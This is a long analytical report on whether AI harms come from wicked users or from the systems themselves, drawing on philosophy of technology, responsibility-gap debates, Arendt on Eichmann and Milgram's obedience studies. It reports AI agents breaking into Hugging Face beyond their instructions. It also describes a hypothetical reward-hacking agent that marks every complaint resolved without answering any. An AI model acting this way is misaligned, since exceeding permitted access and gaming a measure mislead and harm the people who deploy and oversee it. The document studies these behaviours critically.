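# Human Wickedness or the Machine Itself: Where the Harms of AI Come From

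## The claim that the danger lies in people, and the terms needed to test it

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where its danger comes from. Some hold that AI is dangerous only because wicked people will use it, as they used earlier tools, and that a world of decent people would have little to fear from it. Others hold that an AI system can cause serious harm that no user, developer or owner wanted, so better people would not remove the risk. The answer affects what governments and companies should do. If the first group is right, the main task is to keep AI from people who would abuse it and to punish those who do. If the second is right, AI systems also need monitoring when decent people control them.

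### The claim in autumn 2026

In late July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that some of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share machine-learning tools. (An agent is an AI system that takes many actions to complete a task without a person approving each one.) Companies then disclosed other break-ins. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Amber Sinha (2026) writes that the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation triggered a month in which fears about safety dominated public discussion of AI. In a poll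 dated 9 September, 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) cites this figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* and adds that critics have faulted the polling firm's questions.

Some critics attacked Coxon personally. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed the extinction scenario but defended Coxon, pointing out that this supposedly entry-level employee had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Other critics ignored Coxon's career and argued, more interestingly, that the public feared the wrong thing.

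The columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, put it most plainly: "it's the humans, not the machines, you should be worried about." He argued that the agents were still under their handlers' control, but that the handlers had encouraged their behaviour and "taken their eyes off the ball". By his account, OpenAI had switched off guardrails to see what would happen, and other companies seem to have left their systems running unattended. He also argued more generally: "Nothing AI does happens entirely on its own." This is true, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the machine. People design bridges and drive over them, yet when one falls, engineers still look for faults in the bridge. And a handler who has stopped watching an agent controls it only in the sense that he could have been watching it.

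Franzen instead fears "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another". He does not fear the systems themselves because he believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and if he is wrong, he expects people to have other, comparably powerful AIs on their side. Both reasons are predictions about how very capable machines will behave, so his confidence that the danger lies with people depends on a view of AI that his opponents do not share.

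Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also rejects the extinction story, but he mainly criticizes the people who tell it. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build things no one else can understand, and he thinks this framing needs challenging more than any probability does. A reader could accept all of this and still have no opinion on whether wicked users or faulty systems do more damage. Mark Sumner (2026), in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, treats the honesty of AI companies' leaders and the danger of their products as separate questions. He writes that the leaders may well be liars and that their products can still cause a worldwide disaster.

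The harshest version comes from the essayist Caitlin Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*. She expects "the same oligarchs and empire managers as usual" doing what they have always done, rather than a vengeful superintelligence. Armies are building AI into their weapons, and rulers may use mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to crush any political movement before it starts.

### The argument as four premises

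No canonical text states the whole argument. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

1. Harm needs someone who wants it. Behind every great crime stands a person or a group who chose it.
2. Wicked people exist, and they seek power. They are therefore likelier than most to end up directing the most capable systems.
3. Past crimes mostly went unpunished, which invites more. Impunity is the absence of punishment for those who commit crimes, and deterrence is the prevention of crime by the prospect of punishment. Where impunity is common, deterrence is weak.
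4. AI adds capability but no danger of its own. It gives its user uplift, meaning that the user can do more with it than with the other tools available, and the user decides what the extra power is for.

It follows that the danger of AI lies in the people who hold it. Johnstone supplies most of the second premise and much of the fourth. Her "as usual" may suggest the third, but she never discusses whether anyone punished the earlier abuses. The third premise comes from the popular form of the argument, and only the historical record can support it.

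The second and third premises give reasons to expect a great deal of deliberate abuse, but a person who is terrified of faulty AI systems can accept both without changing his mind. The first and fourth include the word "only". Without those two premises, the argument shows that wicked people are one danger among several, which hardly anyone denies. A forum discussion of a Los Angeles Times op-ed, *The real AI nightmare*, centered on this point. The op-ed contained the sentence "The real danger is us". A reader who shared the worry about AI serving the wrong people objected that this phrasing set up "a false conflict between goals that are otherwise arguably complementary". The reader argued that nobody can promise that an AI system will serve good ends without first being able to promise something about how it will behave.

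Taken literally, the first premise is false, since ferries sink and medicines poison patients although nobody wanted either. A defender can repair it in two ways. One is to restrict it to the very largest harms, on the ground that these need planning and persistence. Hiltzik does this when he relies on a study by the research organisation RAND, which treated human action as a requirement for AI-driven extinction. The other is to loosen "wants" to "is at fault", so that the ferry company with its rusted hull counts as the human behind the sinking. Most people who say that humans are to blame seem to make this second change without noticing. The premise then holds, but it is no longer about wickedness.

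### Three human faults

An AI system involves at least three parties. The developer is the company that built it, the deployer is the organization that puts it into use, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. Sometimes one company is all three, as when a lab tests its own agents.

A user may be malicious, meaning that he wants the harm. Franzen fears this, as does Johnstone when she writes that "stupid and evil" humans fully control AI.

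A developer or deployer is negligent when it fails to take reasonable care to prevent a harm it does not want. Most of the commentary on the break-ins is about negligence. Jess Miers (2026), writing on Bluesky, blamed security engineers who moved too fast and misconfigured their own test environments, and compared the result to a robot dog nudging open a door that was already open. Eoin Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents "were not properly restricted". Deployers can be careless too. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that overstated claims for AI have encouraged its use in war and health care, where people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its output even when it is wrong.

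Incentives can also push decent people towards harm. A company that would like to test its product for another six months may release it now because a rival will. Such a race can happen even if no participant is wicked, or even careless by industry standards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Markov Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, lists these races among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other kind of harm more likely, along with corporate indifference, accidents and coordination failures.

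"Humans are to blame" may mean any of these, and only the first concerns the moral character of users. Writers who use the phrase often move between them. Johnstone's title refers to evil warmongers, but one of her main examples is a CNN report that an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely described a Chinese shipment of nuclear weapon components, and that American aircraft were already in the air before human intelligence caught the mistake. Nobody in that account wanted to attack a ship over a nonexistent cargo. A few paragraphs later she makes a point about incentives, describing an arms race in which "nobody's willing to tap the brake pedal for fear of falling behind". John and Nisha Whitehead's *The End of Man* (2026) was still making the general claim in November, and it warned against people who stop thinking and taking responsibility. Karl Bode, in *The Problem With AI Is Shitty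 Human Beings*, complains that talk of doom draws attention away from "very ordinary human failures", which are far from villainy.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Prison may deter a swindler, but it does little to prevent an engineer from forgetting to close a network connection. Inspections, liability and a second person checking the work are better remedies for such mistakes, and a race between companies or states calls for rules that bind all of them at once. Both problems would remain even if nobody intended harm.

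The word "blame" also covers two ideas. People are causally responsible for a harm if they helped bring it about, and morally responsible if they deserve blame for it. The engineer who designed the ferry's engine helped bring about every voyage, including the last one, but may deserve no blame. Hiltzik's principle that human activity lies behind everything AI does establishes causal responsibility, but it cannot establish moral responsibility or rule out other causes.

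### Four kinds of harm

Grey and Segerie sort the risks of AI by whether primary responsibility lies with people who use it as a tool, with the system itself, or with the way many systems and institutions interact. This report adds a separate fourth category for plain mistakes, because the dispute about human wickedness requires distinguishing a system that gets things wrong from one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

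Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. For example, a scammer might clone a young man's voice and call his grandmother to ask for money. The system may work exactly as its makers designed it.

An error occurs when the system fails to do what it was meant to do. For example, a traveller asks a chatbot for the last train home, and it names one that stopped running years ago.

Misalignment means that a system competently pursues something its makers and users did not want, or pursues their goal by means they would reject. Suppose a shop sets an agent to clear its backlog of customer complaints and measures progress by the number marked "resolved". The agent could mark every complaint resolved without answering any of them. Specialists call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing in a way the measure's designers did not intend.

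Structural harm comes from competition or incentives among many actors, even though none of them intends it and no system malfunctions. For example, job applicants use AI to send out hundreds of applications because everyone else does, employers use AI to filter them, and good candidates get overlooked. Matthew Butterick makes a similar argument about liberal democracy in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He argues that AI working as intended will gradually corrode it by concentrating capital, and that this needs no "malign actors or AI malfunction".

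AI-originated harm consists of error and misalignment, and comes from behaviour that no user, developer or deployer asked for or wanted. Saying that a system "pursues" something describes a pattern in its behaviour and does not imply an inner life. Critics of humanlike language sometimes accept that the behaviour occurred but reject the words used to describe it. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called one popular retelling of the Hugging Face break-in dangerously misleading because of its language about AI "civilizations", but in the same post he accepted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*).

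Grey and Segerie expect most harms to combine several causes. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

### Two counterfactual tests

Because cases can mix human and machine causes, we cannot tell from labels alone who or what made the difference. A counterfactual test is more useful. We change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and ask whether the harm would still have occurred. Two such tests are relevant to the dispute.

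- Would the harm have happened with a well-meaning and careful user?
- Would it have happened with a system that did only what was wanted?

In the second test, "wanted" has to mean wanted by the person giving the instructions. A swindler wants the cloned voice, so a system that supplies it has done what was wanted, even if its developer hoped it would refuse. Otherwise every successful fraud would be blamed on the machine rather than the swindler.

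| | A system that did only what was wanted: harm still happens | A system that did only what was wanted: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-meaning, careful user: harm still happens** | Structural harm (the flood of job applications) | Error or misalignment (the unanswered complaints) |
| **Well-meaning, careful user: no harm** | Misuse (the cloned voice) | Human fault and system fault together (a lawyer files a chatbot's invented court cases without checking them) |

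If AI is dangerous only because wicked people use it, the serious cases should gather at the lower left of this table, and the upper right should contain nothing worse than nuisances. Evidence can support or undermine this prediction, unlike the statement that humans are behind everything.

In the lower right, the two sides talk past each other because each can point to the cause it prefers. On Miers's account of the break-ins, careful testers would have prevented them. But the break-ins also would not have happened if the agents had done only what the testers wanted. Hiltzik's remark that OpenAI removed the guardrails to see what would happen does not change this, because wanting to learn whether a system will break in is different from wanting it to break in. If Miers and Hiltzik have the facts right, both answers are no, and the break-ins belong in the lower right.

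The tests have weaknesses. "Careful" must mean the care one can reasonably expect, since a traveller who checks every train against the printed timetable has no use for the chatbot. If the answer to the first question is no, the user may have been malicious or merely careless, so one has to ask about each separately. Neither test covers what a different developer would have done. The shop's complaints agent belongs at the upper right, but a developer who had chosen a better measure might have prevented the harm, so anyone investigating negligence has to ask about the developer as a third question. Two yeses also don't mean that nobody is to blame. When many companies are racing, replacing any one of them with a perfectly responsible company may change nothing, because a competitor would do the same thing a month later.

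## Whether a tool can share responsibility with its user

The idea that AI adds capability but no danger of its own is a special case of an older doctrine that philosophers call the neutrality thesis, which holds that technology is neither good nor bad and only how people use it is. Noam Chomsky reportedly illustrated it with a hammer, which "doesn't care" whether its owner builds a house with it or crushes a skull. The better-known version is the American National Rifle Association's "Guns don't kill people; people kill people." Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, notes that people mostly assert the thesis as if it were obvious, and that developers can use it to evade responsibility for what their products do.

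### Pitt's argument for neutrality

Explicit defences are rare, but the philosopher Joseph Pitt wrote one in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). He defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action. As Heyndels reconstructs the argument, if an artifact such as a bridge or a gun contained a moral value, observers should be able to find it there, but they can't. Someone who takes a gun apart finds a barrel, a spring and a firing pin, and none of these endorses anything. Pitt concludes that artifacts cannot embody values. He adds that even if they could, it would be so hard to identify those values that the claim would be insignificant or trivial.

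Heyndels makes two objections to Pitt's argument. The first is that Pitt confuses a value, which is something people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, with the act of endorsing it. If values are acts of endorsement, only people can have them, so the definition already assumes that artifacts have none. The second is that Pitt describes artifacts as mere physical objects, when what makes them artifacts is that somebody made them for a purpose. Observers can establish that purpose, and once they know what the spikes on a city bench are for, they can easily identify the value behind them. Because Pitt says that artifacts *cannot* embody values, a single possible counterexample is enough to refute him.

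Heyndels has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it matters less for AI than one might expect, because something can be dangerous without embodying any values. Ice on a road has no values or purpose, and cars still skid on it. Even if Pitt is right about values, a language model could still be dangerous when decent people use it. So anyone who wants to show that AI adds no danger of its own has to prove more than the neutrality thesis.

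### Low bridges and angry gunmen

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argues against a related view, that only the social or economic system around a technology matters. He grants that this view has "an obvious wisdom", since it makes people look at who developed a device and under what circumstances, but he holds that machines and structures can themselves embody "specific forms of power and authority". His famous example is a set of parkway bridges by the New York planner Robert Moses, who on Winner's account designed them to make certain places harder to reach by public transport. Heyndels notes that later scholars have disputed this history, but a bridge too low for buses keeps them out whatever its designer intended, even after his death.

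If Moses did intend the effect, a person who locates all danger in human beings can easily accept the example by moving the blame from the user to the designer. The sociologist Bruno Latour makes a more radical reply in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*. He writes that, for the NRA, a person is already good or bad before picking up the gun, and the gun only speeds up the act. The NRA's opponents think the gun turns a good citizen into a killer. Latour thinks both sides are wrong to treat the person and the gun as finished things with fixed goals. When an angry man who is too weak to take revenge picks up a gun, his goal may change from injuring to killing. The actor is then a combination of the two, a "citizen-gun". Latour concludes that responsibility for the action "must be shared among the various actants", his word for anything, human or not, that contributes to an action.

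Latour's account explains how shootings come about better than either slogan does. But he supports his claim that holding a weapon changes what people want with an example rather than data. The "responsibility" he spreads around can only be causal, since nobody proposes to hold the pistol legally responsible. His account is also too general to explain anything specific to AI, since he applies it equally to a chimpanzee with a sharpened stick and to the US Air Force.

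### The hammer, the gun and the agent

The neutrality thesis fits a hammer almost perfectly. Winner would struggle to find a social arrangement that a hammer favours, and although Latour's angry man may become a little more dangerous with one in his hand, the result depends almost entirely on who swings it and at what. But a hammer with a loose head is itself a hazard, because the head can fly off and hit a bystander however well-meaning the carpenter is.

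A gun contributes more, giving its owner range and speed and, if Latour is right, sometimes a worse intention. Winner's concern is closer to how a society with many guns differs from one with few. But the shooter still picks the target and the moment. An essay from IEET, an institute for technology ethics, contrasts guns, which make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way, with autonomous weapons, which "can kill people by themselves".

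With an AI agent, the user names a result and the system works out the steps. The shop manager who wanted a cleared backlog never suggested marking unanswered complaints as resolved. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces how such a step comes about, deliberately setting aside whether the outcome is good or bad. The agent's software sends a request to a language model, which returns recommended actions. The software then activates its tools and receives their results. At each stage, the paper assigns responsibility to whichever component receives an input and acts on it. Even when the model's advice is inappropriate, the agent "chooses whether and how to implement it". Unlike a hammer, an agent has points between the user's action and the result where different software would have changed the outcome. The paper's claim would be odd as a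 statement about blame, but as a causal claim it identifies those points.

The user's request is also only one of several influences on what happens. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists others, including the standing instructions in the system prompt, text the model has generated, other agents and sensor data.

The analogy with a passive tool fails when the system chooses how to carry out an instruction. If a person gives two systems the same instruction about complaints, and one answers them while the other hides them, the difference cannot come from the person. Two guns might differ in the quality of their safety catches, but neither interprets an order.

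None of this requires free will. AIhub, a site that publishes writing about AI research, points out that "autonomous" has two incompatible meanings. Computer scientists use it for a system that operates without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers, following Kant, use it for a being that governs itself. The comparison with the hammer fails only in the computer scientists' sense.

### Code as human writing

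Dominik Schlienger (2025), in *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI*, thinks the comparison with the hammer still holds: "The computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand." His university presented his argument under the headline *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*. He argues that computers run on code, which is a kind of human writing. He borrows the philosopher Jacques Derrida's observation that a text stays readable after its writer has gone, and can work in contexts nobody wrote it for, without acquiring a mind of its own. His main opponent, the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, believes that some technical systems think for themselves. She denies that code is writing in Derrida's sense, because moving it into another programming language may make it unintelligible. Schlienger answers that a French text is unintelligible to most English speakers too. He concludes that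 the thinking in a machine belongs to the people who wrote, built and run it.

Some critics told him that his view might fit simple if-then programs but nothing more advanced. He replied that chatbots are the best example of it because, as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had argued, language models learn from the form of language without access to its meaning.

Even if Schlienger is right that all the meaning is human, the machine may still do things that no human meant. Derrida's observation that a text goes on working in contexts its author never saw, if anything, helps to explain how unintended harm is possible, because such a text can have effects its author never wanted. Schlienger also writes that humans have written every line of software code. But much of a neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, which the training process sets and no programmer writes.

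He doesn't deny that AI can be dangerous, but he attributes its harms to "(sloppy) human thinking", and sloppiness is carelessness rather than wickedness. So even this strict version of the neutrality thesis doesn't support the idea that AI does damage only when people are wicked.

His suspicion of the word "autonomous" is harder to dismiss. If a company persuades the public that its product acts on its own, the people who control the product can use that belief to avoid blame. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) describes the same incentive, since calling models "agentic" can shift blame from corporations and developers onto opaque neural networks. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) adds that portraying the machine as independent conceals the vast human labour AI depends on.

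### The responsibility gap

Other philosophers fear that for some harms there will be nobody to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. If a candle burns normally and the house catches fire, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

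Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own way of walking to improve its performance. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. In another example, an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could perhaps prove that waiting times would eventually approach the best possible average, but not that an elevator would come promptly for this particular passenger.

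Matthias describes how programmers lose control of their machines in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can find a mistake and correct it. One who trains a neural network gets a large table of numbers whose effects she can discover only by testing. She has even less control with reinforcement learning, because the system learns by trial and error while people use it, so errors are part of how it works. An agent may also act where its maker can't see it, and she may hear of a fault only much later. Matthias writes that such faulty behaviour "must be attributed to the machine itself". Society can either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody deserves the blame.

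Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. An aircraft under the direction of an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It made no targeting error and misread no order. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, and they no longer control a system that learns from experience, just as parents don't control children who have left home.
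- The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose this target.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) supports his view that the machine itself cannot be responsible. It argues that moral responsibility requires thoughts that are about something in their own right and the ability to recognise actions as one's own, and that language models have neither.

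The obvious reply is that whoever decided to release the system knew it was unpredictable and should answer for the decision. Sparrow reports that armed forces already prefer this approach for existing weapons: an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target. Matthias comes close to it in a footnote, where he allows that the elevator company may be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. Elsewhere he insists that responsibility requires foreseeing the particular event, and says knowing how 97% of elevators perform doesn't help. Yet we often blame people who could foresee only the kind of harm they might cause. We blame a man who sets off fireworks in a crowd, even though he cannot know whose eye he will injure.

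Sparrow answers that if the weapon really chooses its own targets, treating it like a stray shell is unfair to the officer. He compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control and too young to be responsible himself. But the comparison counts against his argument, because a commander who sends a ten-year-old into battle with a rifle bears heavy blame for what follows, and his lack of control over the child increases that blame.

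Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the gap on different grounds. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can expand to include new technological entities, whereas the argument from release assigns responsibility to a person and leaves the machine out. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap, where one exists, is not necessarily a problem. One of Matthias's own examples illustrates this. If a technician steers a Mars rover by radio from Earth and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

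The argument from release works well when an identifiable company or officer took a known risk, but less well when many people each made a small contribution. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a paper on this problem explains that designers, engineers, data scientists and managers all shape a system, and that people leave or change jobs before anything goes wrong. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent with no identifiable owner and suggests that the state may need ways to hold the AI itself accountable. Some responsibility gap therefore remains, though it is probably much smaller than Matthias believed.

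### Who deserves blame, and where the hazard comes from

Suppose a dog bites a postman because its owner left the gate open, knowing that it snapped at strangers. The owner is wholly to blame, and the dog's part in the bite doesn't reduce her share. But the dog's temperament also explains the bite, since a placid dog behind the same open gate would have let the postman pass. Knowing this also helps the owner prevent another bite, whether by training, a muzzle or a stronger latch.

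A tool can share causal responsibility with its user in this way without sharing moral responsibility, and more of one doesn't mean less of the other. Sparrow relies on this distinction when he says his subject is moral and legal responsibility rather than "mere causal responsibility". The two can also apply at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* separates who was at fault for an accident from what a person ought to do in future. We can ask about a dog's temperament before it has bitten anyone, when there is nothing yet to blame the owner for.

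Several familiar conclusions about AI fail once we separate the question of who is to blame for a harm from the question of what caused it. Critics who blame OpenAI for the break-in at Hugging Face may be entirely right, but that wouldn't explain why its agents behaved as they did. A language model cannot deserve blame, but it can still be a source of harm, as asbestos is. A company also can't excuse itself by pointing to its model's strange behaviour, because once it knows of the behaviour it has to take more care, as the owner of a bad-tempered dog does. We can therefore accept Schlienger's demand that people answer for AI while rejecting his claim that the danger lies only in people.

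The debate about the responsibility gap further weakens that claim. Matthias and Sparrow disagree with their critics about who should answer when a learning system does something that nobody wanted. Critics who hold the developer or the officer responsible for releasing the system still accept that this can happen. The examples in this debate are mostly imaginary, however, so they show that AI-originated harm is possible but not how common or serious it is.

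Deciding who is to blame can still make people safer, because a dog owner who expects to pay for the next bite has a reason to prevent it. But unless she knows why the dog bites, she can only chain it up or get rid of it. Similarly, a developer held responsible for a model it doesn't understand can do little more than restrict the model or withdraw it.

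## What history shows about wickedness, punishment and later crimes

Blaming one person for a harm makes others more careful only if they expect to be blamed too. According to the popular argument about AI, criminals have rarely had reason to expect this, because wicked people committed the great crimes of the past, few of them were punished, and their successors noticed. We can use historical evidence to test whether wicked character caused the great crimes and whether the lack of punishment led to more.

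### Eichmann and the question of motive

The best-known dispute about wickedness concerns Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Argentina in 1960, and a court in Jerusalem tried him the following year. Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political theorist who had escaped from occupied France, covered the trial for the New Yorker. She wanted to see such a man "in the flesh", and he struck her as a clown. He talked in clichés and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. She called this thoughtlessness, and coined the phrase "the banality of evil" to describe the evil it made possible.

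*The Trial of Hannah Arendt* (Humanities, 2014), a magazine essay, describes an Eichmann who knew what he was doing and told the court at length how good he had been at it. In Arendt's view, he never stopped to ask whether it was wrong to send trainloads of people to be killed, and the only wrong he recognised was failing at his job. This account is subtler than the one readers often take from Arendt, that Eichmann merely did as he was told. She was most troubled by how many others were like him.

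Most historians now think Arendt misjudged Eichmann. The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth studied what he wrote in Argentina before his capture and found a committed anti-Semite who understood exactly what he was doing, as Beckerman reports in *Taking the Banality Out of Evil*. The historian Deborah Lipstadt reached a similar view, according to The Forward's *Arendt on Trial*. Richard Wolin adds, in Jewish Review of Books' *The Banality of Evil*, that Arendt was already writing about Eichmann's "bizarre vacuousness" four months before the trial began.

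Eichmann's own words are poor evidence in either direction, because in Jerusalem his life depended on looking like a minor clerk, and in Argentina he had old comrades to impress. His conduct during the war is better evidence. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, point out that he worked out the practical details of the "final solution" himself. He also defied Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, when he thought Himmler was not committed enough to extermination, which a man who only wanted to please his superiors would not have done.

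The historian Christopher Browning concluded that Arendt "grasped an important concept but not the right example". The American Interest (2014) says this sums up the opinion of most historians. Browning had studied a better example, a battalion of German reserve policemen, many of them middle-aged men from Hamburg. Before their first massacre in Poland, their commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. Stangneth also still considers Arendt's concept indispensable. *Rereading Eichmann in Jerusalem* argues that facts alone cannot settle the controversy. This seems right about Arendt's general claim that people without murderous motives can take part in murder, since one badly chosen example doesn't refute it.

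Eichmann, as Stangneth portrays him, fits the premise that a great crime requires someone who wants to commit it. But as Haslam and Reicher stress, he believed he was doing right. A government trying to keep dangerous tools away from the wicked would probably look for criminals and sadists, and a diligent official committed to a cause might pass all its checks.

### Milgram's shock machine

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, tested in a laboratory whether ordinary people would hurt someone on command. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what they believed was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner", who sat in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. For each mistake the learner made, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a fake shock generator, marked from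 15 to 450 volts. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and after 315 volts he made no sound. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Milgram had asked 14 psychology students how many people in a hundred would go on to give the strongest shock, and their average guess was 1.2. Of the 40 men in the experiment, 26 did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 laughed nervously. They had nothing to lose by refusing, since they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened. The result is hard to explain by cruelty, and fear of punishment doesn't explain it either.

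Milgram later ran many variations. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock. The rate varied widely with the setup, as a selection of the conditions shows.

| Arrangement | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switch while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 |
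| The learner sat in the next room and did not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and could be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The learner was a friend or relative of the participant | 3 of 20 |
| The participant chose the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

When participants could choose the shock level, 39 of 40 stopped short of the maximum. If people in the other conditions had shocked the learner because they enjoyed it, far more would have gone to the maximum when nobody was urging them on. It is more worrying that nearly everyone kept going when somebody else pressed the switch, the highest rate in any condition. A similar distance from the act may matter when people leave a dishonest task to an AI system.

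Ethics committees later discouraged full repetitions. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, took 70 adults through one version but stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first protests aloud. He chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who had passed it went on to the end. Burger's participants were only slightly less willing to continue than Milgram's. Elms (2009), once Milgram's research assistant, questioned how far this counted as a replication. The doubt is reasonable, because Burger measured how people respond to a first protest and inferred the rest from how people behaved in the 1960s. Even so, his result makes it hard to believe that people today would simply refuse.

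Psychologists still disagree about why people went on. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that participants believed in the cause of science. They note that participants tended to comply when the experimenter appealed to the needs of the experiment, and typically refused when he told them they had no choice. After the study, one participant wrote that he was "happy to have been of service". But the evidence about the phrases is weaker than it looks, because the experimenter gave the flat order only to the most reluctant participants, who had already resisted three milder requests.

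Later tests have given this reading mixed support. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports an online version in which people persisted longer for neuroscience than for social science in two studies, but not in a third. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026), participants sent real, mildly painful shocks, and those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as those who didn't.

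Milgram's own recordings also cast doubt on the idea that participants obeyed because they cared about the research. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 sessions and found that no obedient participant followed the memory test's procedure throughout. These participants broke its rules in 48.4% of their turns on average, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who eventually quit had broken the rules in only 30.6% of their turns before quitting. People who cared about the memory research would be unlikely to ruin it this way, although panic could have made even them rush.

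Researchers also disagree about whether participants thought they were hurting anyone. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews recorded immediately after the sessions. According to The Psychologist, they found little sign of devotion to science and considerable doubt that anyone had been seriously harmed. Researchers writing in Scientific American reply that, in Milgram's data, participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real. Both findings may be correct, since the experimenter had told participants that the shocks were painful but would do no permanent damage.

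Whatever the motive, changing the arrangements changed how many people obeyed without altering anyone's character. Character still made some difference, because 14 of the 40 men in the first study refused in the same room where the other 26 obeyed.

### What remains of "bad people do bad things"

The Holocaust had leaders who wanted it, and in Milgram's laboratory an experimenter told participants to give the shocks. These cases are consistent with the premise that someone chose every great crime, but they count against the idea that wicked people do the damage while decent people stand aside. Milgram wrote that the Nazi policies might have begun in one person's mind, but could be carried out on such a scale only if a very large number of people obeyed. None of this evidence bears on the further claim that wicked people seek power, since Arendt studied one official and Milgram assigned the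 roles himself.

A murderous ruler's need for helpers may matter a great deal for AI, because helpers sometimes refuse. Anton Schmid, who led a German patrol in Lithuania, instead supplied the Jewish underground with forged papers and trucks until he was arrested and executed in 1942. Arendt thought everything might have been different if there had been more people like him. If AI systems can do the work of human helpers, a murderous ruler will need fewer of them. That is a reason to fear wicked people more, and also a reason to care whether the systems themselves would refuse.

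Some writers apply Arendt's idea to the people who make AI. The Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) describes "good people, with good intentions" who cause harm by carrying out their tasks. The essay concedes that AI developers are not committing evil in the way Eichmann did, but this difference weakens the comparison more than the essay admits. Eichmann's task was to deliver people to their deaths, whereas the harms in the essay, such as loneliness and lost jobs, are mostly side effects, so "negligence" and "structural harm" describe them better than "evil" does.

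### Trials before and after Nuremberg

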